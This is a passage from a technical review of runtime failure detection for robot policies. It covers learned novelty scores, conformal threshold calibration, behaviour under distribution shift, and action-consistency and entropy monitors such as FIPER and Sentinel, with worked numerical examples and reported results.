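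Seligmann and colleagues also measured performance without fixing a threshold. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a monitor can detect most failures while most of its alarms are correct. VLA-FAIL averaged 0.94 with X-VLA and 0.77 with π0.5. An uninformative score would have averaged roughly 0.53 and 0.43, the shares of rollouts that failed.

The choice of features affected the results more than the choice of formula. On the same fixed-noise features from π0.5, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.72, random network distillation 0.73 and logpZO 0.76. Using features with the noise left in lowered random network distillation's result from 0.73 to 0.49. Mahalanobis distance was the quickest to prepare, taking 70 minutes compared with 153 and 183 for the other two. While the robot runs, VLA-FAIL adds 1 millisecond to π0.5's 77 and 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136.

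### Monitoring a humanoid's body

A camera may not show a humanoid's foot slipping or someone pushing it from behind, but its joint angles, joint speeds and motion sensors register both quickly. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, built a monitor for the Unitree G1 from such readings. A network with a memory of recent readings computes an expected value μ_i and a spread σ_i for each reading o_i. The score for that reading, apart from a constant, is

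ℓ_i = ½ [(o_i − μ_i)² / σ_i² + log σ_i²]

A joint that is 0.1 radians from its expected angle adds 2 to the first term if its usual spread is 0.05, but only 0.02 if the spread is 0.5. The monitor raises an alarm if any single reading or the average over all readings is too unusual. Checking readings one by one helped considerably, because many faults affect only a few joints.

Munn and colleagues trained the monitor on normal simulated runs of policies for walking, throwing and mimicking two dances. At a setting that gave false alarms in 0.5% of normal simulated runs, it detected 67% and 75% of the disturbed runs in the two dance tasks, while the best alternative detected 44% and 42%. On a real G1, the disturbances included pushes, collisions, extra loads and motor faults. The monitor, with an added check for readings outside their normal range, detected 56 of 63 disturbed runs and gave one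 false alarm in 15 normal ones. Fifteen normal runs are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 30%. The monitor itself takes 1.6 of the 20 milliseconds between commands.

These results concern disturbances, but a robot can often absorb a push without falling. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network to recognise unavoidable falls, using 81,920 simulated runs with shoves, slips, trips and delays. They labelled the first two-thirds of each fall as safe and the last 100 milliseconds before impact as falling, and excluded the uncertain part in between from training. The network gives false alarms less than 0.1% of the time. Training it requires examples of failure, but a simulator can produce falls without breaking a robot.

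A humanoid's instructions can also be unfamiliar. *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained on recorded human motion to follow whole-body movement commands. The controller predicts which commands are plausible given the body's recent history. If a command's Mahalanobis distance from the closest kind of plausible movement exceeds 3, a filter pulls the command back to that limit. In simulation, the robot got through 83.1% of 136 implausible movements without a fall or dangerous collision, compared with 50.0% to 70.6% for three other controllers. The figure dropped to 64.7% when the researchers removed the filter, the controller's predictions and its practice at recovering from falls all at once, so this test does not isolate the filter's contribution. They acknowledge that the filter detects unfamiliar behaviour and not physical risk. The controller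 has no camera input, so a familiar arm swing would pass the filter even with a child standing in the way.

Which body states count as unfamiliar also depends on the robot's training. *StableMimic* (2026) describes a humanoid controller that practised getting up from many fallen poses, and reports that it recovered in all 100 trials in which a push knocked the robot over. A monitor built for a controller that had only practised standing would raise an alarm at every one of those poses.

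### Harmless novelty and familiar failures

FAIL-Detect's hardware tests show that these scores can raise false alarms when conditions are unfamiliar but harmless. When Xu and colleagues set thresholds using only ordinary rollouts, some scores flagged every rollout that began in unfamiliar conditions, including the successful ones. The researchers note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and suggest that those should perhaps count as failures. Thresholds based on successes in the new conditions worked better, but a developer can collect such successes only after learning what the new conditions are.

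In familiar scenes, the scores catch many failures, because failing often makes the scene unfamiliar. In the peg task, FAIL-Detect's score jumped as the square slipped out of the gripper. A warning when the object is already falling comes too late if the object is a cup of hot tea above someone's lap.

VLA-FAIL can miss a failure if both the features and the plans look ordinary. Seligmann and colleagues give as examples a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. Their results may also overstate how well VLA-FAIL works in familiar scenes. Most policies failed in the altered layouts and did much better in the familiar ones, so a score that only recognised an altered layout would have predicted many of the failures.

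One remedy is to train the score on failures. Cheng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMP*, argue that standard detectors measure departure from the training data rather than from what the policy can do safely, and so miss movements that were in the training data but that the policy never learned to do safely. They used failures in simulation to train an estimate of whether a four-legged robot with an arm would stay safe. They then arranged the features representing its commands so that riskier commands lie further from the centre, and pulled any that lay too far out back towards it. With targets behind the robot, 46.9% of simulated runs ended without an unsafe state, up from 4.7%. The gripper was still 79 cm from its target on average, so the gain was mostly in safety rather than in doing the task. "Safe" here refers to limits such as motor torque and contact force on the robot, and does not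 cover where a bystander is.

### When a person steps into view

If the training data contain no people and someone sits down beside the kitchen arm, the effect on the score seems, from the formulas, to depend heavily on the method. The tests of FAIL-Detect, RC-NF and VLA-FAIL did not measure this effect.

The Mahalanobis distance might jump or barely move, depending on which features the person changes. Some features may hardly vary in training, and VLA-FAIL adds 10⁻⁶ to every variance so that it never divides by zero. If a feature had no variance in training and the person shifts it by 0.01, D² rises by 0.01² / 10⁻⁶ = 100. The same shift in an independent feature with a variance of 1 adds only 0.0001.

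Clustering after compression can instead miss a person, because principal component analysis discards the directions that varied least in training, and those may be the ones in which a person would show up. Xu and colleagues also found that their learned scores sometimes relied on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, more than on the images.

RC-NF uses only data about the task's objects and the robot's state, so a person beside the arm affects the score only by hiding or moving an object or disturbing the arm. Monitors of the robot's body readings, such as RAPT, likewise detect a person only through physical contact.

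A score that rises sharply when a person appears would stop the robot whenever anyone came near, whether or not they were in danger. Developers could prevent this by including people in the training data and in the rollouts that set the threshold. But people would then count as familiar wherever they were, so a hand resting beside the cup might get much the same score as a hand under the closing gripper.

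## Setting the alarm threshold

If a monitor's threshold is too low, the kitchen arm will stop during handovers that would have gone well, and if it is too high, the arm will carry on through failures. Developers often set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples. It can keep false alarms below a chosen rate, but only in conditions like those of the examples.

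### Ranking successful rollouts

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the general recipe. For a monitor, it has four steps:

1. Run the policy in the conditions where it will work, and keep n successful rollouts that played no part in training the score.
2. Record the highest score in each rollout, because a single crossing of the threshold is enough to raise an alarm.
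3. Choose the accepted false-alarm rate d, and sort the n highest scores from smallest to largest.
4. Set the threshold at the value with rank k = ⌈(1 − d)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 50 rollouts and an accepted false-alarm rate of 10%, (1 − d)(n + 1) is 0.9 × 51 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46, so the threshold is the 46th smallest score. With 10 rollouts and an accepted rate of 5%, the rank is 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, which rounds up to 11. There are only ten scores, so no finite threshold can guarantee 5%. Even a threshold at the highest score allows a false-alarm rate of 1 in 11, or 9.1%.

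The lowest false-alarm rate that n successful rollouts can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). A 5% rate therefore needs at least 19 rollouts, a 1% rate needs 99, and a 0.01% rate (a 99.99% level) needs 9,999. At two minutes each, 9,999 rollouts would take two weeks of running day and night.

Published tests on real robots often use far fewer rollouts. Römer and colleagues calibrated their monitor, FIPER, with ten successful rollouts per real task and averaged its results over ten accepted false-alarm rates, from 10% down to 1%. By the formula, ten rollouts are enough only for the 10% rate. They also trained part of the score on the same rollouts, which tends to make the calibration scores too low. They acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate data, but report that sharing the data worked well in their experiments.

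### Why the ranking works

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new rollout comes from the same source as the calibration rollouts, so that their order carries no information. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, set out the argument. If 50 old scores and one new score are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. It exceeds the 46th old score only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. In general,

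P(new score ≤ k-th smallest old score) = k / (n + 1)

This argument says nothing about how the score works or how the scores are distributed, so it holds for any score, good or bad.

The 9.8% is an average over all the sets of 50 rollouts that the developers might have collected. Feldman and colleagues note that the actual false-alarm rate resulting from any one set follows a beta distribution. With 50 rollouts and the 46th value, about one set in nine gives a rate above 15%. Developers can choose a higher rank to guard against an unlucky set, as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does. Using the 49th value keeps the rate at or below 10% for about 97% of sets, but the higher threshold will probably lead to more missed failures.

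The rate is also an average over conditions. A false-alarm rate of 10% could mean 2% in five homes out of six and 50% in the sixth, perhaps because that family has a glass table. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, point out that errors can be correlated even when each case meets the guarantee on its own. They consider this a minor concern for a driver who rarely needs a collision warning, but a larger one for a company with many vehicles, where several warnings could fail together.

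### Thresholds that vary during a rollout

Many scores rise and fall during a normal rollout. Suppose the kitchen arm's score is usually about 1 while it reaches for the cup and about 4 during the handover, with harmless peaks up to 6. A constant threshold has to be about 6, so a score of 5 during the reach raises no alarm even though it is five times the usual value.

Setting a separate threshold for each step, so that 10% of successful rollouts exceed it at that step, does not limit the overall false alarm rate to 10%, because a rollout counts as a false alarm if it crosses the threshold at any step. If 20 steps were independent, 88% of successful rollouts (1 − 0.9²⁰) would cross at least once. Real scores change gradually, so the true figure is usually lower. Römer and colleagues tried a step-by-step threshold and state that their guarantee does not cover it. Accepting only 0.5% at each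 of the 20 steps would guarantee the 10% limit, but would need at least 199 rollouts.

Functional conformal prediction solves this by treating the whole curve of scores as one example. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed the method for curves in general, and several robot monitors use a version that limits only high scores. Developers divide the successful rollouts into two groups. From group A they calculate the average score μ(t) at each step t and a width w(t), which can be larger at steps where successful rollouts differ more. For each rollout j in group B, they then find the largest deviation at any step:

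R_j = max over t of (s_j(t) − μ(t)) / w(t)

They rank these values as before and call the chosen one K. The threshold at step t is μ(t) + K·w(t). If K is 2 and the width w(t) is 0.5 during the reach and 1 during the handover, the kitchen arm's threshold is 2 during the reach and 6 during the handover, so a score of 5 during the reach now raises an alarm. The guarantee covers the whole rollout because each R_j is based on the worst step.

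Only group B counts towards the rank, so the method needs more data. *ReAP* (2026), which describes a monitor that predicts the risk of failure, puts about 30% of successes in group A and 70% in group B. With 50 rollouts, group B has 35, and a 10% rate requires the 33rd value. With ten rollouts, group B has seven, but the required rank is eight, so no finite threshold exists even at 10%. *ReAP* uses ordinary quantiles without the small-sample correction, so it claims no guarantee for a finite number of rollouts.

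A threshold that depends on time can also misjudge a slow rollout. If the person takes the cup three seconds late, the monitor may compare a normal waiting score with the threshold for an arm that is already moving away. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which describes another VLA monitor, pads all calibration rollouts to the same length by repeating each one's last score, but this does not align their stages. *ReAP* also builds a threshold on a timeline divided into stages.

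### What the guarantee leaves out

Agia guarantees for one monitor that, without distribution shift, the probability of an alarm at any point in a new successful rollout is at most the chosen rate. This does not limit missed failures. With the rate set at 10%, a random score unrelated to the robot would satisfy the guarantee but miss about 90% of failures. Angelopoulos and Bates make the general point that the guarantee holds for any score, but its usefulness depends on the score.

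The guarantee also doesn't give the probability that an alarm is correct. *SAFE* (2025) and *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), which both describe monitors for VLAs, treat an alarm as a declaration of failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − d. When d is 0.1, the nominal confidence is 90%, but the share of alarms that are correct can be much lower. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rollouts fail, and the monitor catches 16 of them and raises false alarms in 10% of the 980 successes. Then 98 of its 114 alarms are false, and only 14% are correct.

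Developers can limit misses by ranking examples of failure instead of success. Luo and colleagues did this for driver warnings and robotic grasping, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 1% in many of their tests. The arithmetic is the same, so guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 recorded dangerous situations, and 0.01% requires 9,999. Nobody could responsibly record that many near a real person. A simulator could supply them, but the guarantee would then hold only if simulated and real dangers were exchangeable.

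*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a similar calibration to limit missed events, also from labelled examples. Feldman and colleagues had a person watch rollouts and stop any that became unsafe. "Unsafe" can then include harm or discomfort that a task-success label would not capture, such as a drone flying too fast near someone, although their experiments concerned gates and obstacles. Their monitor raises an alarm when the robot comes close to a situation that resembles a recorded danger, so it may miss a danger unlike any of the recorded ones. With 25 recorded dangers, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1 in 26, or 3.8%.

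### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails when the robot meets conditions unlike those of its calibration rollouts, which is what the monitor is supposed to detect. This is less of a problem if an alarm means only that conditions are unfamiliar, because the monitor then works like an ordinary statistical test. The null hypothesis is that conditions are familiar, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score would be too unusual if that were true.

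The chosen false-alarm rate no longer applies when developers use the same threshold to distinguish failure from success in new conditions. Successful rollouts in those conditions may also score high, as they did in Xu and colleagues' hardware tests.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured how far the alarm rate can drift. They scored each planning step by how much a VLA's actions disagreed across four wordings of the same instruction, and set a threshold that 10% of steps should exceed. When they calibrated the threshold on one group of LIBERO tasks and applied it to another, 39% of steps exceeded it. When they calibrated and tested on different tasks from the same group, 15.6% did.

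The rate also rose when the robot responded to the score. Li and colleagues had a controller replan more often when disagreement was high, so more of its planning steps fell in those situations. The share above the threshold rose from 15.6% to 33.3%. An arm that slows down when its score rises could have a similar problem, because it spends longer in the situations that raised it.

Monitors for VLAs nevertheless often face tasks missing from their calibration data. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* calls this standard practice and says that exchangeability then holds approximately. Li and colleagues' results show how rough that approximation can be, although they used a different score and counted planning steps rather than whole rollouts.

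### Keeping the threshold valid

The simplest remedy is to recalibrate with successful rollouts from the new conditions. This works only if someone has noticed the change, the policy still succeeds often enough to supply those rollouts, and conditions then stay the same. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour as reasons a robot in long-term use may need repeated recalibration. For a home robot, each recalibration could require dozens of supervised handovers.

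Developers can instead calibrate on deliberately varied conditions, which works if future conditions resemble the chosen variations. However, fifty rollouts in each of ten kitchens provide only ten examples of a kitchen, not 500. To guarantee a false-alarm rate for a new kitchen, developers could take the highest score from each kitchen and rank those ten scores. The lowest rate they could guarantee would then be 1 in 11.

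If new conditions contain the same situations in different proportions, developers can weight the calibration examples to match. If glass cups appear in 5% of calibration rollouts and 20% of handovers in the new home, each glass-cup rollout gets four times its original weight. Developers must know the new proportions, and weighting cannot make up for a situation that never occurred in calibration. Li and colleagues suggest weighting as one possible repair for their controller. Another is to recalibrate on the controller's own rollouts and repeat until its behaviour and threshold stop changing.

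Designers can also raise the threshold to allow for a limited shift in the data. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a method that assumes the new data lie within a stated statistical distance of the calibration data. One such distance, total variation, is the largest difference in the probability of any event between two distributions. If it is at most 0.05, a threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms is guaranteed to produce at most 10% after the shift.

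The limit on total variation has to be realistic, but nobody can measure it in advance for conditions the robot hasn't met. In Li and colleagues' test, the share of scores above the threshold rose from about 10% to 39%, so the total variation was roughly 0.29 or more. With a limit that large, no finite threshold can guarantee that the share stays at 10%, because up to 29% of the new scores could be arbitrarily high.

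Adaptive methods adjust the threshold as results come in. To target a 10% false-alarm rate, a simple version raises the threshold by 0.9 units after each false alarm and lowers it by 0.1 units after each success without an alarm. These changes balance when one success in ten triggers an alarm, so the long-run rate tends towards 10% even if conditions drift. But if the robot stops at every alarm, nobody learns whether the rollout would have succeeded, and so whether the alarm was false. The guarantee also applies only to the long-run rate, not to the next handover.

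Some newer work addresses the case where changing the threshold changes the robots' behaviour. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, robots update the safety margins they use to plan, which can invalidate the guarantee behind those margins. The method accounts for the effect of each update by comparing the scores before and after it under the same random conditions.

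### A test based on performance

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) test a policy's performance rather than scoring novelty. They check whether the policy performs worse over several trials than a mathematical bound allows. Each trial gets a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failure.

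The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Before training, the researchers choose a probability distribution over possible policies. Training shifts this distribution towards policies that perform well on the training examples, and the researchers then draw one policy from the shifted distribution. The theory guarantees, with high probability, that this policy's average loss in new environments of the same kind is at most its average training loss plus a margin. The margin shrinks with more training examples. It grows as training shifts the distribution further, because a large shift may reflect quirks of those examples.

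For a robot arm trained in simulation to grasp 500 mugs, Farid and colleagues report a bound of 0.1 with 99% confidence. In other words, the arm should fail on at most 10% of similar mugs. A few failures in a row could still be bad luck, so the test adds an allowance that depends on the number of trials, n. It declares a shift if

average cost > 0.1 + √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n)

where δ′ is the accepted probability that chance alone explains the excess. If δ′ is 4%, the total risk of wrongly declaring a shift is at most 5%, including the 1% risk that the bound itself is wrong. With ten trials, the allowance is 0.40, so the arm must fail at least six times.

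The test also limits the opposite error, classifying conditions as familiar when the policy's average performance has become worse. It does so only if the cost is clearly below a corresponding lower bound, and otherwise returns "unknown". An "unknown" does not count as an error, so the guarantee does not ensure that the test will detect most harmful shifts. For the mug policy, with the same 4% allowance, the test would need more than 160 trials without a failure to classify conditions as familiar.

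Because the test measures performance, it rarely flags harmless novelty. In one simulated drone experiment, a new arrangement of obstacles barely changed the drone's average performance. Two standard novelty detectors flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while Farid and colleagues' test flagged 0.1%. Their test also detected strong wind from a fan, which did not show up in the drone's depth images. But it did not detect a shift after ten real flights through narrower gaps, a change meant to make the task harder.

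When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, the test detected the shift after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. Three failed grasps are acceptable if they reveal that a robot can't pick up bowls, but even one failure is too many if the arm hits someone's face. Because the test scores each attempt only after it ends, it could help people decide whether a robot should keep working in a particular home, but it cannot stop the arm during a handover. Farid and colleagues suggest that future versions use predicted scores, so that the robot would not have to fail first.

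## Detecting failure from the policy's actions and progress

A policy outputs its next movements before the robot makes them, so a monitor can check these plans for signs of failure. It can sample several plans from the same observation and measure how much they differ, or compare each new plan with the previous one. Neither check works when a policy fails while producing consistent plans, so some monitors add other evidence, such as a judgement of the robot's progress from video or a score for how unfamiliar its observations are.

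### Counting options instead of measuring spread

A monitor based on variance can rate a policy with no clear route as more certain than one with two good routes. If the kitchen arm's sampled plans split evenly between passing 10 cm to the left and 10 cm to the right of a person's arm, their standard deviation is 10 cm, although every plan is good. If the policy has no clear route and scatters its samples evenly over a strip 16 cm wide, their standard deviation is only 4.6 cm.

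Entropy avoids this error. The monitor divides space into cells, finds the share p_c of samples in each cell c, and computes

E = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

With cells 2 cm wide, the samples from the two good routes split evenly between two cells, one for each route, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The scattered samples are spread evenly over eight cells, which gives 3 bits.

Römer and colleagues use a version called action-chunk entropy in their monitor, FIPER. At each planning step they sample 30 to 256 action chunks, depending on the task. They compute the entropy of the predicted gripper positions separately for each future step in the chunk, then add up the results, because a single histogram over whole chunks would need far too many samples.

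Entropy still rises with the number of good options. A policy that chooses evenly among six good ways to stack blocks has an entropy of log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, close to the aimless policy's 3 bits. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that varied demonstrations can raise the entropy of successful rollouts, which raises the threshold and leads to more missed failures.

### Comparing each plan with the last one

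Agia, Sinha and colleagues introduced a monitor called Sentinel in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024). One of its two parts, STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), checks whether the policy keeps to its plans. Like VLA-FAIL's later check, it uses the steps that two consecutive chunks both cover, but it samples a batch of plans each time and compares the two batches, whereas VLA-FAIL compares one old plan with one new plan. A policy with two good routes therefore gets a low inconsistency score as long as it keeps producing both in the same proportions.

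One of the distances that Agia and colleagues use is the maximum mean discrepancy:

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)], where k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / β)

Here a and a′ are plans from the old batch, b and b′ are plans from the new one, E is the average over pairs, and β sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The similarity k is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for plans that are far apart. For the kitchen arm's two routes, the distance works out as follows:

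| Old plans | New plans | D |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 2 |

The last row shows the erratic behaviour that STAC should detect. The middle row shows normal behaviour, because the arm has to choose a route at some point, but it also raises the score. Römer and colleagues blame this effect for STAC's poor results in their tests, where it detected only 9% of failures in a block-sorting task and 35% in a block-stacking task.

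STAC adds up the distances from the start of the rollout and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful rollouts. The total can reveal slight, persistent jitter, but it also grows with time. Failed rollouts often last longer than successful ones because they run until the timeout. Römer and colleagues found that running totals detected failures late, mainly because of this difference in length.

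Frequent replanning also weakens STAC. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, it caught 95% of failures when the robot carried out eight actions between plans, 78% with four actions and 61% with two. Agia and colleagues explain that not much changes within two actions, so consecutive plans look alike. A robot near people should replan often so that it can respond to their movements, but STAC may then miss more of its failures.

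### Judging progress from video

A policy can also fail while acting consistently, for instance by stalling or putting an object in the wrong place. Agia and colleagues distinguish these task progression failures from erratic ones, and added Sentinel's second part to detect them. This part sends a general vision-language model a video of the rollout so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model writes its own questions about the video, answers them, and concludes with "ok" or "failure". Sentinel raises an alarm if either part does.

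The two parts caught different failures:

| Task | Caught by STAC | Caught by video model | Caught by either | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mostly erratic failures (simulated) | 99% | 77% | 100% | 87% |
| Covering an object with a cloth (simulated) | 12% | 85% | 88% | 89% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 80% | 90% | 100% | 90% |

In the cloth task, the policy tended to move smoothly and release the cloth before reaching the object. Monitoring the variance of its sampled actions detected none of these failures. The chair results come from only ten failures and ten successes.

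The results depended heavily on the choice of video model. GPT-4o worked well in the box and chair tasks but raised false alarms in 95% of successful cloth rollouts, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the cloth task and took a majority vote over three different prompts. When they showed the models a single image of the box task instead of a video, no model recognised more than 7% of the successes. They expected these results to improve with newer models.

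GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to respond, and the researchers queried the video model twice per rollout. They argue that this delay is acceptable because task progression failures do not need urgent intervention. This is a reasonable argument for a cloth dropped beside a box, but not for an arm moving steadily towards someone's face. At half a metre per second, the arm would reach a face one metre away in two seconds.

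The video model's alarms in the cloth task also came late, after 12 seconds on average with a time limit of about 13. Agia and colleagues ran their detectors on recorded rollouts, and the reported times appear to exclude the wait for the model's answer, since the paper lists some GPT-4o alarms at 5.6 seconds.

Sentinel's prompt mentions unsafe actions, but the researchers scored it only on whether the robot completed the task. They removed successful rollouts with unacceptable behaviour, such as jitter, from the calibration data, because the monitor would otherwise treat that behaviour as normal. Developers of a home robot could also remove rollouts in which the arm bumped into someone. Even then, STAC would detect such a collision only if the policy's plans became inconsistent.

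### FIPER: requiring two warning signs

FIPER combines an observation score with an action score. The observation score applies random network distillation to the features that the policy computes from its camera images and other sensor readings. The action score is the action-chunk entropy. FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent planning steps:

η_O(t) = the sum of the last w_O observation scores

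η_A(t) = the sum of the last w_A entropy scores

The detector raises an alarm at step t only if η_O(t) exceeds the threshold γ_O(t) and η_A(t) exceeds γ_A(t). The windows reduce the effect of brief spikes. Römer and colleagues require both conditions because a policy may cope with an unfamiliar scene, and its plans may scatter briefly in a successful rollout.

FIPER was tested on three simulated tasks and two real ones, after calibration on 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and ten for each real task. The tests provoked failures by changing the sizes of objects, the target positions, the starting position and twist of a rope, or the starting pose of a chair. The alarm times below are averaged over the detected failures and given as fractions of the longest rollout's duration.

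| Task | Test rollouts | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks into boxes (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 57% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 62% | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 44% | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 100% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.33 |
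| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 20 | 100% | 93% | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Average | | 91% | 65% | 0.78 | 0.30 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two percentages. Römer and colleagues also report a time-weighted accuracy, in which a failure detected 30% of the way through a rollout counts as 0.7 instead of 1. FIPER averaged 0.65 on this measure. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 0.5, as would one that stopped every rollout at the first step.

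FIPER had the best averages of the methods tested. STAC reached a balanced accuracy of 0.68 and a time-weighted accuracy of 0.57, while logpZO, the density score from FAIL-Detect, reached 0.69 and 0.60. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window lengths and threshold type using its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat too high.

Most of FIPER's advantage came from the entropy score, which reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74 on its own. Adding the observation score changed accuracy by at most 0.01 in the three simulated tasks. It raised accuracy from 0.82 to 0.85 in the rope task and from 0.80 to 0.96 in the chair task. These two tasks had only 40 test rollouts between them.

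FIPER's best windows covered 25 and 50 planning steps, but the longest rollout in the chair task had only 22. Both scores in that task were therefore running totals from the start, rather than sliding-window scores.

None of the five tasks measures harm to a person. If a robot pushed the chair into someone's shin and then tucked it under the table, the trial would count as a success, and a monitor that raised no alarm would be scored as correct.

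### The effect of the alarm rule and threshold

Römer and colleagues also tried raising an alarm when either score exceeded its threshold, and compared three kinds of threshold:

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Step by step | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Both scores | Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Both scores | Constant | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
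| Either score | Step by step | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |
| Either score | Conformal band | 98% | 18% | 0.08 |
| Either score | Constant | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |

FIPER's main results use the step-by-step threshold, which at each step is the average calibration score plus a multiple of the standard deviation (for instance, 1.28 for a 10% false-alarm rate). The paper's false-alarm guarantee covers the conformal band but not this threshold. With the conformal band, FIPER caught 72% of failures instead of 91%, and its alarms came much later.

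Even the thresholds with a guarantee gave more false alarms than intended. The accepted false-alarm rates ranged from 1% to 10% and averaged 5.5%, but the conformal band stopped 16% of successful rollouts and the constant threshold stopped 13%. Römer and colleagues attribute the excess to the altered test conditions, which the guarantee does not cover.

With the step-by-step threshold, the either-score rule caught every failure largely because it raised an alarm in almost every rollout, including 95% of the successful ones. In failed rollouts, the alarm came on average after only 2% of the maximum time, perhaps often before anything had gone wrong.

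Römer and colleagues suggest using the either-score rule with the constant threshold when a failure could endanger people. Compared with FIPER's main version, this combination caught two percentage points more failures, but it also stopped 57% of the runs that would have succeeded, instead of 35%. Its main benefit was earlier alarms, which came after 20% of the maximum time instead of 30%. That difference could matter more near a person than in a block-stacking task.

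### Why the both-scores rule misses confident failures

FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores are high, so it cannot detect a failure in which the policy is confident as measured by entropy. In such a failure, the sampled plans stay in tight clusters and η_A(t) never exceeds its threshold. The kitchen arm could then reach smoothly for a person's hand instead of the cup without triggering an alarm, even if the observation score were very high.

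FIPER must therefore miss at least as many failures as there are confident ones. It missed 9% on average, so at most 9% of the failures in these tests were confident by this measure. The results for individual tasks suggest that such failures account for most of the misses:

| Task | Missed by entropy alone | Missed by FIPER |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 24% | 25% |
| Stacking blocks | 16% | 16% |
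| Pushing a T-shaped block | 1% | 2% |
| Folding a rope | 0% | 0% |
| Pushing a chair | 0% | 0% |

The comparison is not exact, because the entropy score used a window of 45 steps when it ran alone.

The 9% limit also depends on a very sensitive threshold. Entropy alone raised alarms in 44% of successful rollouts, so even a little scatter counted as a warning. With the constant threshold, the both-scores rule missed 41% of failures, while the either-score rule missed 7%. So in at least a third of failures, one score crossed its threshold but the two were never above their thresholds at the same time. The results do not show which score was too low, so up to 41% of failures could have been confident by this stricter standard.

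### When failing policies look calm

Römer and colleagues tested policies that had each learned a single task, and VLAs may fail differently. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) examined failed rollouts of three VLAs on ten long LIBERO tasks. π0 commonly repeated the same unsuccessful grasp while its consecutive plans agreed closely. OpenVLA often nearly stopped moving, and π0-FAST tended to make large, swinging arm movements.

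A simplified version of STAC that compares single plans detected failures much better for π0-FAST, the swinging policy, than for π0, the repetitive one. For π0-FAST, its AUC for telling failed rollouts from successful ones was 0.84 on three of the tasks and 0.73 on the other seven. For π0, the AUC was 0.48 on the same three tasks, which is no better than guessing, and 0.64 on the other seven.

Ma and colleagues also trained a detector to predict a score that rose with inconsistent plans and large movements. With the π0 policy, the detector's AUC for identifying failures averaged only 0.36, which means failed rollouts usually scored lower than successful ones. With π0-FAST, the same method reached an AUC of about 0.76.

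Seligmann and colleagues found similar reversals on a real robot, again measuring the area under the precision-recall curve. In the drawer task, entropy scored 0.89 and STAC 0.18 with X-VLA, but entropy scored 0.31 and STAC 0.72 with π0.5. They sampled 32 plans per step for both methods and had to run the methods on recordings because neither could keep up with a VLA in real time.

Repeated sampling reveals only the variety that a policy has learned to produce. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead makes small changes to the VLA's weights and measures how much the resulting actions disagree. Disagreement suggests that the policy has learned too little that is relevant to the situation. This method could expose some failures in which all the samples from the original network agree, but not those in which the altered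 networks make the same mistake.

A monitor can also learn which action patterns precede failure, if developers have recordings of failures. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network on the disagreement between consecutive plans, the size of the planned movements, the elapsed time and the instruction. The network needs no plans beyond those the policy has already produced, and it adds about 3 milliseconds per check. It reached an AUC of 0.80 on the tasks it was trained on and 0.71 on new ones, using only the first quarter of each π0 rollout on LIBERO. The simplified STAC reached 0.65 on both.

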